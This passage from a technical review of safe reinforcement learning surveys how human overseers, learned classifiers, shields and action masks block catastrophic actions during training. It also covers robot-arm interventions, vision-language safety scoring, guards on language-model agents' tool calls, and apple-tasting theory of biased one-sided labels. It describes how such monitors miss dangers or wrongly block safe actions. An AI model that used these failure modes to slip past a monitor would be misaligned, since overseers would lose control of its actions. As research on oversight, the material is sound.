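Saunders and colleagues chose "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can still prevent just before they happen. In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can always move up. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

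This choice meant that the overseer needed no skill at the game and only had to notice when a catastrophe was imminent. It also meant that the classifier only had to predict what would happen next, so it didn't need the recursion of a safety critic. Replacing a blocked action with a simple one such as "up" was enough every time.

A last-moment block would come too late for the car that needs three steps to stop before a wall. An overseer who knows the car's braking distance could block earlier and label actions correctly, but this takes expertise, and the exact moment to step in is harder to judge. The zeros in Pong and Space Invaders are therefore evidence only about harms that a last-moment correction can prevent. Saunders and colleagues expected their scheme to be more useful for such harms.

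### What the labels cost

The overseer's total time is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames watched per catastrophic frame, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The time was this short only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that reliably from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. Training a classifier therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer.

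Overseeing harder games would take even longer. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a large building, falling off a ledge could count as the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee it. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, the oversight would take about two and a half years nonstop. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games.

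Blocking can also keep the agent away from the examples the classifier needs. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough shots at the other two barriers would take 70 hours of labelling. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

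One suggestion for reducing the time the overseer must spend was to have the agent seek out catastrophes while the overseer is there to block them. Another was to call the overseer only when the agent nears a danger or an unfamiliar state, but the program that decides when to call would itself have to detect every new kind of catastrophe.

### Adding a model of the environment

An agent that can predict the results of its actions needs fewer real steps to learn, and therefore less oversight. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the next state and reward. At each step, their program generated random sequences of actions, used the network to evaluate them, and executed the first action of the most promising sequence. After 200 episodes, the program used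 the successful ones to give a policy-gradient agent a good starting policy. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to the first 1,000 steps, and a classifier trained on those decisions then took over.

They tested this in two small grid worlds, one with fire squares to avoid and one with water. The table gives the number of catastrophes over 1,200 episodes:

| Method | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
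| Policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with classifier | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with classifier | 7 | 22 |

The model-based agent also produced better training data for the classifier. In the water world, the classifier was 89% accurate after training on 1,000 labelled steps from the model-based agent, compared with 78% for the same number from the ordinary agent. With 2,000 steps, accuracy rose to 100% and 86%, respectively.

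However, these scores can be misleading. The classifier trained on 750 steps from the ordinary agent caught every dangerous action in the held-out test set, but its accuracy was only 55% and only 52% of its blocks were correct. Those figures imply that it also blocked nearly nine in ten safe actions. The classifier trained on 1,000 steps from the model-based agent also caught every dangerous action in its held-out test, yet the agent it was protecting ended up in the water 22 times during training.

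Prakash and colleagues judged one action at a time. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues used a learned model to look further ahead. Before each action, their program simulates the next few steps under the current policy, and a classifier trained on human labels estimates the probability of catastrophe at each simulated step. If any of these probabilities exceeds a threshold, the program blocks the action and a planner chooses a safer one. For the car that needs three steps to brake, a simulation of three or more steps would reach the wall while there was still time to stop.

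The look-ahead also made labelling easier, because the overseer only had to mark when the agent was in the obstacle, and the simulation identified which earlier actions led there. Each label took about 0.1 seconds. Xu and colleagues kept ρ low by hiding the penalties for catastrophes, so that the agent did not learn to avoid them, and by starting some episodes near the obstacle. Labelling took about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 hours for a simulated four-legged robot.

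They ran two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one, the puck can stop in a single step. In the other, its top speed is 0.025 and it can slow by at most 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes 13 steps. While braking, it travels about as far as it would in six steps at full speed, so the ten-step simulation they used gives enough warning.

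Xu and colleagues also adapted the 2017 scheme to these tasks, using the same classifier and method of replacing actions. It worked when the puck could stop at once but did not reliably protect the agent in the other four tasks, although it still allowed far fewer catastrophes than occurred with an unprotected agent. Their own method allowed almost no catastrophes in either puck task and substantially reduced them in the other three. The two methods also differed in exploration and penalties, but the contrast between the two puck tasks suggests that the look-ahead accounts for most of the improvement.

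An engineer has to set the simulation length for each task, and Xu and colleagues found that the classifier was sensitive to its settings. The model also needs training before it can predict anything. In their experiments, the agent first took 100,000 random steps. The published algorithm includes no safety check during those steps, which could do damage on a physical robot.

### Human labels on physical robots

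More recent work has moved from games to robot arms, where a person can demonstrate failures instead of waiting for the agent to make them. In *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), an operator steered an arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to cause, such as pushing an object into a wall. The operator also demonstrated the task and how to recover from near-failures. Together, these demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task, because the operator spent hardly any time waiting for failures.

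Their method is the closest recent successor to the 2017 scheme. Like Xu and colleagues' method, it simulates the next few steps with a learned model. If the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy trained on the demonstrations takes over. In three tasks on a physical arm, with 50 training episodes each, this reduced failures requiring human help by 73.1% on average. In four simulated tasks, where scripts and noisy policies supplied the demonstrations, the average reduction was 43.6%, which still left between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes per task over a million steps. Replacing the look-ahead with a safety critic like the one in Recovery RL increased failures in every simulated task, by up to 92%.

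In other systems, a person keeps intervening throughout training. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator pressed a pedal to take control of a robot hand when it was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. A model learned to predict the next takeover, and training steered the policy away from actions likely to cause one. The model did not block any actions. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps by the end of training, compared with 11.3% without the model. Each result comes from one operator and one training run, so the model may have learned that operator's habits as well as the dangers.

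*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a module to make the corrections itself, which cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a version that keeps learning as the robot improves, reduced that share to 0.77%, compared with 54.03% when a person made all the corrections. But the original module steps in when the robot stops making progress, and the newer one picks the controller with the highest predicted reward. Neither learns to recognise danger, and the newer system relies on human takeover as its safety override. Someone therefore still has to watch, and watching accounts for most of the human time in Saunders and colleagues' formula.

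### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, could in principle watch the robot in place of a human. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses one to score every camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. It adds up the weighted scores and calibrates the total using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. This requires far fewer labels than labelling every frame. A safety critic trained on the scores reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average across five tasks, compared with an earlier method that penalises unsafe behaviour. The critic changes how the policy learns, but does not stop the robot from carrying out an unsafe action during training.

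*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) comes closer to blocking dangerous actions. It describes a filter that takes a safety rule in plain language and intervenes when a robot's proposed action may break that rule. It also compares how eleven vision-language models perform at judging failure. The filter is designed for robots in use, whose policies have already learned their tasks.

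A classifier can block an action in time only if its score changes before the harm occurs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this with CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a description. They used its scores to adjust the reward in a driving simulator, without blocking any actions. In the hardest setting, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. In a separate racing task, they found no rise in the scores during the 40 steps before each collision, so the scores could not have triggered a block in time. Newer models may well do better, but they would need to pass the same test before replacing a human overseer.

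## What happens to early training and to final performance?

Blocking bad actions helps an agent most at the start of training, when it chooses almost at random and would otherwise keep cutting episodes short. Bad actions that the predictor fails to block also do most of their harm in this period, because the agent still proposes many of them. Blocking permissible actions can lower final performance, because it may permanently rule out the best policy.

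### Why the gain comes early

Suppose an untrained agent has four actions in every state, and one of them is fatal. Choosing at random, it survives one step with probability 0.75 and 20 steps with probability 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If the reward is 20 steps away, the agent needs about 315 episodes on average just to survive long enough to reach it once.

Suppose a predictor blocks 95% of the fatal choices, and the program draws again after each block. On any draw, the agent executes the fatal action with probability 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 and a safe one with probability 0.75. The risk of death per step is 0.0125/0.7625, or 1.64%, so the chance of surviving 20 steps is about 72%. The average episode lasts 61 steps instead of 4.

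This assumes that the predictor's errors are independent across draws, but a trained classifier always gives the same output for the same state and action. If it misses the fatal action in 5% of states and catches it in all the others, the risk per step is 1.25% and the chance of survival is 78%.

The gain is this large only because a bad action ends the episode. If a bad action just wasted a step, the random agent would still use 15 of its 20 steps well, and a perfect predictor could increase that number by only a third. The gain also shrinks as the policy improves. An agent that proposes the fatal action on 1% of steps has an 82% chance of surviving 20 steps without the predictor and a 99% chance with it.

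Exact shields have produced early gains of this kind. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer trained PPO agents in two grid worlds, with five runs per setting, and computed the shields from a model of each world. In the slippery cliff world, agents earned a high reward early in training whether their shield allowed a 1% or a 0.1% risk of ending up in the lava.

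In the other world, an opponent patrols the grid. The agent loses 1 point if the opponent catches it and 0.01 points for every step. The shield assumed the worst possible opponent and allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The unshielded agent might have matched the shielded one with longer training, and the results are learning curves without exact figures, so the size of the speed-up is unclear.

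### When the best policy stays available

Blocking actions only removes options, so it can't raise the best available return. It leaves that return unchanged if at least one optimal policy never takes a blocked action in the states it reaches. Wrong blocks in other states may make that policy harder to find, but they don't lower its return. If every optimal policy takes a blocked action in some state it reaches, the best available return falls.

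Suppose the only optimal route requires 20 particular actions, and the predictor wrongly blocks each of them with an independent probability of 2%. The whole route stays open with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the predictor blocks the best route about one time in three. A route of 100 actions would stay open only about 13% of the time.

Alternative routes help a lot. If errors are independent, at least one of three equally good routes that share no actions stays open 96% of the time. Real errors aren't independent. For the same average error rate, errors that cluster in similar states leave more routes untouched, but a single cluster can block several routes at once.

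A stricter blocking threshold improves early survival but worsens the final result. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold so that the predictor blocks 99% of fatal actions instead of 95%, but also wrongly blocks 5% of good actions instead of 2%. The random agent then survives 20 steps more than 90% of the time, but the 20-action route stays open only 36% of the time.

A shield can lower final performance even when the learning algorithm is proven to converge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats the shield and the environment as one combined environment, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with the shield, but only to the best policy the shield allows. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that an inaccurate shield can discard actions that are both safe and optimal.

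A learned predictor also changes during training. For this case, *RECREG* (2026) proves that Q-learning converges to the best safe values if the errors in the safety labels disappear over time. A wrong label can shift an update by up to the largest reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so persistent errors can leave the values permanently wrong.

*ProSh* (2025) gives a bound for a shield that relies on a learned model of costs. Let d be the cost the designer will accept and Δ the largest error in the model's estimates. If the agent starts with a budget of d + 2Δ, some shielded policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy that keeps cost within d. But the guaranteed limit on cost rises to d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, that is d + 1.02. If each accident has a cost of 1, this limit allows roughly one more accident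 per episode than the designer will accept.

Sometimes a lower return is exactly what the designer is after, as when a shield rules out the profitable shortcut across the verge.

### Hand-written rules that do part of the work

Politowicz and colleagues tested their permissibility shield on three simulated tasks, with five runs each. They wrote all the blocking rules by hand. The baselines were standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms without a shield.

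| Task | What the rule forbids | With the rule | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a moving cart | Moving the cart away from the direction of tipping, once the pole has tipped past 3° and is still falling | Converged in 200 episodes | Had not converged by 500 episodes |
| Lane keeping | Steering towards an edge when the car is more than halfway to it | Converged in 40 episodes | Struggled to reach a solution |
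| Flappy Bird: steer a bird through gaps between pipes | Flapping above the gap, or not flapping below it | Average reward of 200 in 1,550 episodes | Same reward in 1,750 episodes |

The saving in Flappy Bird is only 11% of the episodes, but it amounted to more than 20 hours of computing time.

In dangerous states, these rules in effect choose the action for the agent, which only has to learn what to do elsewhere. CartPole and Flappy Bird have only two actions, so forbidding one selects the other. In the lane task, flipping the sign of a forbidden steering value turns the car back towards the middle. A learned predictor would first have to get the same knowledge from data. The gain in Flappy Bird may have been smaller because the agent learned from screen images, and a rule about flapping does little to help it interpret them.

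Politowicz and colleagues also compared their rules with two existing kinds of shield. A precomputed shield computes a set of safe states in advance by solving a game between the agent and its environment. A model-based shield uses a supplied model to simulate what could follow an action, and rejects the action if every simulation ends in an unsafe state.

The precomputed shield did better than the permissibility rule early in CartPole training, but its agent learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. In lane keeping, the shield required a simplified version of the task with five steering settings. Its agent learned a competitive policy but often let momentum carry the car close to the right edge. In Flappy Bird, the shield prevented every unsafe action, but the agent never solved the game.

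Politowicz and colleagues give several reasons. In CartPole, the safety definition covered the pole's angle but not the cart's position, although running out of track also ends the episode. The precomputed shield credited rewards to the proposed action, while their own method credited them to the executed action. They also suspected that the agent used the shield as a "crutch" and didn't learn the consequences of its actions.

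The two methods credited rewards differently, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Part of the permissibility rules' advantage could come from more accurate reward records rather than better blocking of actions. Running the precomputed shield with rewards credited to the executed action would have separated these two effects.

The model-based shield performed worse than the permissibility rule in CartPole and lane keeping. Its simulations kept finding safe outcomes even when the car was dangerously close to the edge. In Flappy Bird, the agent using this shield learned faster than all the others at first, but ended up performing worse than even the unshielded agent.

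As in the earlier work of Mazumder et al., the main finding is faster training. The experiments provide less evidence about final performance. Politowicz and colleagues stopped plotting at maximum performance because they argued that many applications need only the best policy found and can ignore any later instability. The curves therefore can't show whether an agent kept its peak performance. The researchers also took the algorithms' settings from earlier work without tuning them, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed some of the gap.

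### Exact restrictions on continuous actions

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) ran a more thorough test in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, with ten training runs per method and settings tuned separately for each. They compared three masks for continuous actions, all with PPO. They computed the permitted actions from known equations of motion or a fixed power limit, so the results are for exact rules.

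The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions towards the centre c of the permitted set:

a′ = c + (λ_permitted / λ_full)(a − c)

λ_permitted and λ_full are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the permitted set and the edge of the full range. Suppose steering runs from −1 (right) to 1 (left), and only left turns from 0 to 1 are permitted, so c is 0.5. A proposal of −0.25 becomes 0.5 + (0.5/1.5)(−0.75) = 0.25. The mask also moves permitted proposals. For example, 0.2 becomes 0.4.

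The generator mask describes the permitted set as a sum of line segments, and the policy chooses how far to go along each one. The distributional mask is the most similar to masking with discrete actions. It sets the policy's probability to zero outside the permitted set and samples from what remains.

The table shows average returns after training. The percentages are the approximate share of the action space that was permitted, and "replacement" means swapping a forbidden action for a random permitted one.

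| Method | Reach a goal around an obstacle (70%) | Stabilise a drone in 2D (28%) | Stabilise a drone in 3D (25%) | Walk within a power limit (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Too slow to run |

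The masked agents also learned faster than plain PPO, which learned nothing useful in some tasks. Replacement matched the masks on the drones but was much worse in the other two tasks.

The large gap in the walking task arose because the episode ended whenever a command exceeded the power limit. About 92% of all possible commands exceed it, so an agent that chose uniformly at random would last about one step. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, plain PPO reached a return of 2,178, slightly above the ray mask's 1,942, but only 0.05% of its actions would have respected the limit. The returns varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The mask let the agent learn under a strict limit with little or no loss in final return, but it didn't make the agent better at walking than PPO without the limit.

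The masked agents learned in fewer steps but took longer to train. In the obstacle task, a training run took about 3 minutes with plain PPO, 42 with the generator mask, and 97 with the distributional mask. Most of the extra time went into computing the permitted sets. A learned predictor would probably need less compute, but it would lack the masks' guarantee.

### When a restriction slows learning

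In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) found a case in which a mask slowed learning. They trained PPO agents in the CARLA driving simulator with hand-written steering restrictions. The restrictions were meant to keep steering smooth and physically plausible, not to prevent accidents.

The unrestricted agent chose among 11 steering values from −0.5 to 0.5. The masked agent had the same 11 values but could generally use only those within 0.2 of its current steering. A "relative" agent chose how much to change its steering, by up to 0.2 in either direction. Another agent always chose among the same five steering values, from −0.2 to 0.2. The table shows how many steps each agent took to reach 60% of the highest reward any agent achieved, and its success rate averaged over 11 test routes.

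| Agent | Steps to target | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative steering | 1.02 million | 78% |
| Five fixed values | 1.41 million | 64% |
| Unrestricted | 1.88 million | 64% |
| Masked | 2.75 million | 64% |

The masked and relative agents could make almost the same steering movements, yet the relative agent learned almost three times as fast, so blocking can't explain its advantage. It more likely learned faster because it had fewer options to compare and because "slightly further left" means the same thing at every steering angle. Redefining the actions may therefore speed up training more than masking them.

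Delavari and colleagues give only one step count per agent, with no spread between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In testing, each agent drove every route five times but always took its most probable action, so the repeats probably added little information. Two other agents, limited to three fixed steering values, earned less reward, probably because this restriction removed actions they needed to manoeuvre well.

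A restriction can also lower an agent's performance even when it permits the optimal action. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests exact safeguards with a training method that calculates how a small change in each action would change the reward. Unmodified safeguards lowered performance compared with training without safeguards, even in tasks where the optimal action was safe.

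Projection shows how this can happen. If the program moves every proposal beyond 0.5 back to 0.5, proposals of 0.7 and 0.8 have the same result, and the agent gets no signal that 0.7 is closer to the permitted range. The optimum was still available under projection, but the agent needed an extra training term, which acts on unsafe proposals, to find it and match the performance of unsafe training.

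### Gains with learned predictors

Most of the large gains above come from rules that were correct from the first step. A predictor that starts untrained can't provide the same early benefit, because it is least accurate when the agent proposes the most bad actions. Pretraining on recordings or human labels can close this gap, but someone has to collect those data.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* directly compares exact and learned masks. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents with three network designs in the dungeon game Craftax. Some of the agents trained with an exact mask and also learned to predict which actions were valid. These agents were then tested both with the exact mask and with their own predictions as the mask. The table shows average returns over four runs.

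| Network | No mask | Exact mask only | Exact mask and predictor, tested with exact mask | Same agent, tested with learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Training with the exact mask raised the final return by 4–13%. Switching to the learned mask after training barely lowered the feedforward agent's return but reduced the hybrid agent's by 11%. The recurrent and hybrid agents then scored slightly below agents trained without any mask, even though the predictors were 99% accurate and had learned from exact labels for every action. An agent that sees only the results of its own actions doesn't get such labels. Because the learned mask was never used during training, the experiment doesn't show how it affects early learning.

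Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a mask learned during training can improve final performance. Their agent matched or beat the final reward of every rival in all 16 puzzle tasks. In the smallest ordinary Sudoku, it tied with four other methods at 1.3. In the largest, it scored 2.7, compared with −0.5 for the best rival and −5.2 for plain PPO. With ten queens, it scored 1.0, and the best rival scored −0.6. As the survival calculation would suggest, the advantage was greatest on large boards, where random play is very unlikely to avoid every violation. However, Han and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and their agent learned only to read the board.

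When the whole predictor is learned, the gains are smaller or less certain. In the text-game experiments of Zahavy et al. and Jain et al., learned predictors mainly sped up training. Their task was also easier than predicting safety, because they only had to learn which commands would have no effect.

Predictors of harm, such as the Atari classifier and the safety critics, have mainly reduced accidents, often with little loss of reward. Their results don't show learning speeding up as much as it did with hand-written rules in CartPole and lane keeping.

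### Language-model agents

A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment in which a learned predictor blocked a language-model agent's actions while the agent was being trained with reinforcement learning, though several projects come close.

*VAM* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a language model that plays chess. The prompt includes an exact list of allowed moves, but the model can still answer with a move that isn't on the list, which ends the episode with a penalty. The setup doesn't use a learned predictor.

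*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the agent itself to handle malicious requests and tools, instead of relying on a separate model to block its actions. *StepGuard* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a separate guard, which checks the individual steps of an agent that uses tools. After its first stage of training, the guard was too strict and judged safe examples much less accurately than unsafe ones. The next stage therefore gave more weight to whichever kind of example the guard was currently judging less accurately.

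In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used a guard with hand-written rules to check every tool call before it took effect. In tests on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When the guard told the agent which rule it had broken and gave it a hint, task success didn't differ significantly from success without the guard. For four of the five models, this feedback led to more successes than a bare refusal. The models weren't learning during these tests, so the results show how blocking affects already trained agents, not how it affects training.

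A language-model agent would probably gain less early in training than the agent in the four-action example, because a pretrained model rarely chooses at random and should propose far fewer fatal actions from the start. The benefit could still be large in tasks where the model often makes harmful choices, such as the hazardous SafeTask episodes studied by Dong and colleagues.

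## How does the predictor become biased when unsafe actions are rarely tried?

A predictor that blocks actions during training also determines which labels it receives next, because the program can record an action's true label only if the agent takes that action. If the predictor wrongly permits a harmful action, the agent takes it and the program records a 0, which helps correct the mistake. But when the predictor wrongly blocks a harmless action, the program records no label, so the mistake stays. A held-out test set lacks these labels too, so it can't reveal the mistake.

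Labels that don't depend on the action being tried avoid this problem. In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, the overseer judged every proposed action, so blocked actions also got labels until the classifier took over.

### How one accident can block an action for good

Suppose a designer tolerates actions that cause harm up to 20% of the time, perhaps because the harm is only a dropped plastic cup. One action causes harm 10% of the time, so it is permissible. The predictor tracks how often this action causes harm and blocks it once the observed rate exceeds 20%.

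Suppose an action causes harm 10% of the time, and the predictor blocks any action whose observed harm rate exceeds 20%. One harm in the first four tries is enough to block the action, because the observed rate is then at least 25%. If the first harm comes on the fifth try or later, the rate is at most 20% and the action stays available. The chance of at least one harm in the first four tries is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Once the action is blocked, the agent never tries it again, so the observed rate never changes and the predictor blocks a permissible action permanently.

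An action that gets through its first four tries can still be blocked later, for example if it causes two harms in its first nine tries. The chance of a permanent block reaches 40% by the ninth try and 44% if the tries continue indefinitely, so most of the risk comes early, when few tries have been recorded.

The predictor does correct the opposite mistake, which is to permit a dangerous action. An action that causes harm 30% of the time has a 24% chance of causing none in its first four tries. If that happens, the agent keeps taking it, the observed rate of harm approaches 30%, and the predictor is certain to block it eventually. A long run therefore removes every such action, along with 44% of the acceptable ones. If ten acceptable actions are each tested independently in this way, the chance that all ten stay available is 0.3%.

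A neural network generalizes between similar states, which can reduce or worsen this bias. Good results in similar states may lower the estimated risk of a blocked action until the predictor permits it again. But one accident can raise the estimated risk of similar actions that the agent has never tried, and the predictor then blocks them without direct evidence that they are unsafe.

### Apple tasting

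Learning theorists have studied one-sided labels since 1992, when *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long) described a learner that gets feedback only on the items it accepts. The learner looks at apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out only about the apples it tastes. For a permissibility predictor, tasting means permitting the action, so tasting a rotten apple is a miss and discarding a good one is a wrong block.

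*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how fast mistakes accumulate when the true rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules. If the learner sees every label, the worst-case number of mistakes over T apples either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. With apple-tasting feedback, it can also grow in proportion to √T.

Two of their examples show when this happens. If exactly one variety of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it meets that variety, so it makes at most one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, a learner that sees every label still makes at most one mistake, but the apple taster's mistakes grow with √T because it learns nothing from the apples it discards. One-sided labels therefore cause few extra mistakes when only a few actions are dangerous, but many more when only a few are harmless.

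Helmbold and colleagues also found a way to turn a learner that needs every label into an apple taster. Suppose the original learner makes at most M₊ misses and M₋ wrong blocks. As Raman and colleagues summarise the result, the apple taster's expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

Wrongly permitting an unsafe action does no more harm than before, because the learner discovers the mistake when it tries the action, but wrongly blocking a safe action does more harm, because the learner can discover that mistake only by trying something it expects to be unsafe.

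The square root comes from balancing the mistakes of tasting rotten apples against those of discarding good ones. If the learner tastes a share q of the apples it would otherwise discard, it tastes up to qT rotten ones over T apples. Each error that makes it discard good apples lasts for about 1/q apples before a tasting exposes it, so M₋ such errors lead to about M₋/q mistakes. The total, qT + M₋/q, is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋).

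With M₊ = M₋ = 10 and 100,000 apples, a learner that sees every label makes at most 20 mistakes, while the bound for the apple taster is 2,010. At the best q, which is 1%, about 1,000 of the mistakes in that bound are rotten apples the learner tasted on purpose.

This calculation counts a miss and a needless block as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best q falls to about 0.1%, which means up to 100 deliberate accidents and about 10,000 needless blocks. Setting q = 0 eliminates deliberate accidents but allows up to 100,000 needless blocks, and no choice of q makes both numbers small.

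The learner doesn't have to choose its tastings at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) proves that when one of the candidate rules is exactly right, any such problem that can be learned at all can be learned without randomness, with mistakes over T rounds growing at most in proportion to √(T log T). In principle, an engineer could therefore use a fixed rule for when to retest a blocked action.

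*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which of n known apples to judge next, as a company chooses which applicants to interview, instead of taking them in the order they arrive. Depending on the candidate rules, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly with √n, or grows in proportion to n. Choosing the order can't bring the mistakes below √n if there are arbitrarily large groups of apples in which all might be rotten and any single one might be the only good one. In such a group, finding one rotten apple reveals almost nothing about the rest. Choosing the testing order therefore helps a predictor only if the result for one action gives information about others.

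### The theory of learning a mask

Apple tasting treats each decision separately. A reinforcement-learning agent also has to reach a state before it can try an action there, and a bad action may end the episode. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) includes both in a theory of how an agent can learn a mask while it learns a task.

In this setting, a list of d known numbers, φ(s,a), describes each state-action pair. The action is valid if the score φ(s,a)·u is positive and invalid if it is negative, where u is a list of d fixed weights that the agent doesn't know. Whenever the agent tries an action, it sees the exact score. After an invalid action, the agent also forfeits the rest of the episode's reward, which is at most 1 per step over H steps. The agent knows everything else about the environment.

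Exact scores make learning fast because each one gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. Suppose d = 2. If an action with φ = (1, 0) scores 0.3 and one with φ = (0, 1) scores −0.5, the weights are 0.3 and −0.5. The agent can then calculate, without trying either action, that one with φ = (2, 1) scores 0.1 and is valid, while one with φ = (1, 1) scores −0.2 and is invalid.

Before it has enough equations, the agent keeps the set of all weights that fit its observations. It certifies an action as valid if the score is positive under all of these weights, and as invalid if the score is negative under all of them. The remaining actions are uncertified. An agent that never takes an action it has certified as invalid can make at most d mistakes during training, because each mistake involves an uncertified action and supplies a new equation.

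The agent rules out an action only when the action is impermissible under every remaining explanation of the data. It therefore never wrongly blocks an action, so the self-confirming block from the tally example cannot occur here.

#### Why some mistakes are unavoidable

Reboul and colleagues prove a lower bound with an environment that amounts to a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which is valid. A wrong door gives the same score wherever the right door is, so the agent can only guess, and each wrong guess costs the whole episode's reward. With 10 doors and 100 steps per episode, the agent opens 4.5 wrong doors on average and loses 450 points. In general, for any algorithm there are weights for which the expected loss over T episodes is at least

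(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

An algorithm called version-space optimism gives the matching upper bound. Before each episode, it finds the weights that fit the data and have the highest predicted reward, then follows the best policy for those weights. If the policy uses only certified actions, the agent receives the predicted reward and loses nothing. Otherwise, it may try an uncertified action, which loses at most H in reward and adds a new equation. The agent needs at most d such equations, so the total loss is at most H · min(T, d).

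For the room with 10 doors, d is 11, so the two bounds are 250 and 1,100 points. They differ by a constant factor and both grow with the number of unknown weights. An agent that can learn validity only by trying actions must therefore make some mistakes, even with noise-free feedback.

#### When planning beats optimism

Two algorithms with the same worst case can perform very differently in an ordinary environment. In another example from Reboul and colleagues, one door leads to the best room, some doors lead to a long corridor, and the rest are invalid. The corridor gives nearly as much reward as the best room. At the end of the corridor, the agent can test the same actions it had at the doors, because they have the same φ. A wrong choice there loses little reward, since the episode is almost over.

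The optimistic agent assumes that every untried door leads to the best room, worth H, while the corridor is worth at most H − 1. It therefore keeps opening untried doors and loses the whole episode each time it opens an invalid one.

Their alternative, λ-planning, restricts the agent to certified actions until it reaches an uncertified one, and adds a bonus λ for reaching it. The algorithm sets λ to the lowest number at which the plan's value equals the most optimistic estimate of the best policy's value. The agent then looks for information where it gives up the least reward to get it.

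Suppose there are 101 doors, of which 1 leads to the best room, 20 lead to the corridor and 80 are invalid, and an episode has 100 steps. The optimist opens 40 invalid doors on average before it finds the best room, and loses about 4,000 points. An agent that plans its tests opens fewer than four invalid doors before it finds the corridor, and loses less than 400 points. It loses about 100 more by testing the other actions at the corridor's end.

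But planning saves reward without preventing mistakes. The planning agent still tries about 40 invalid actions, most of them at the end of an episode. Saving reward is useful in the applications that motivated Reboul and colleagues, such as building design, where checking whether an action is valid may require extensive simulation. However, if an invalid action sends a car off a cliff, crashing on the last step is no better than crashing on the first. A designer who cares about accidents would have to assign the same large penalty to a failure at any step.

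Another experiment compared the two algorithms in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. The agents learned their masks from exact scores. When they started without a mask, λ-planning did only slightly better as d grew. When they started with the mask from a similar earlier task, both algorithms lost much less reward, and λ-planning outperformed the other algorithm at every value of d except the smallest. Planning needs some certified actions, so it gains more from prior knowledge.

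#### Which assumptions real tasks break

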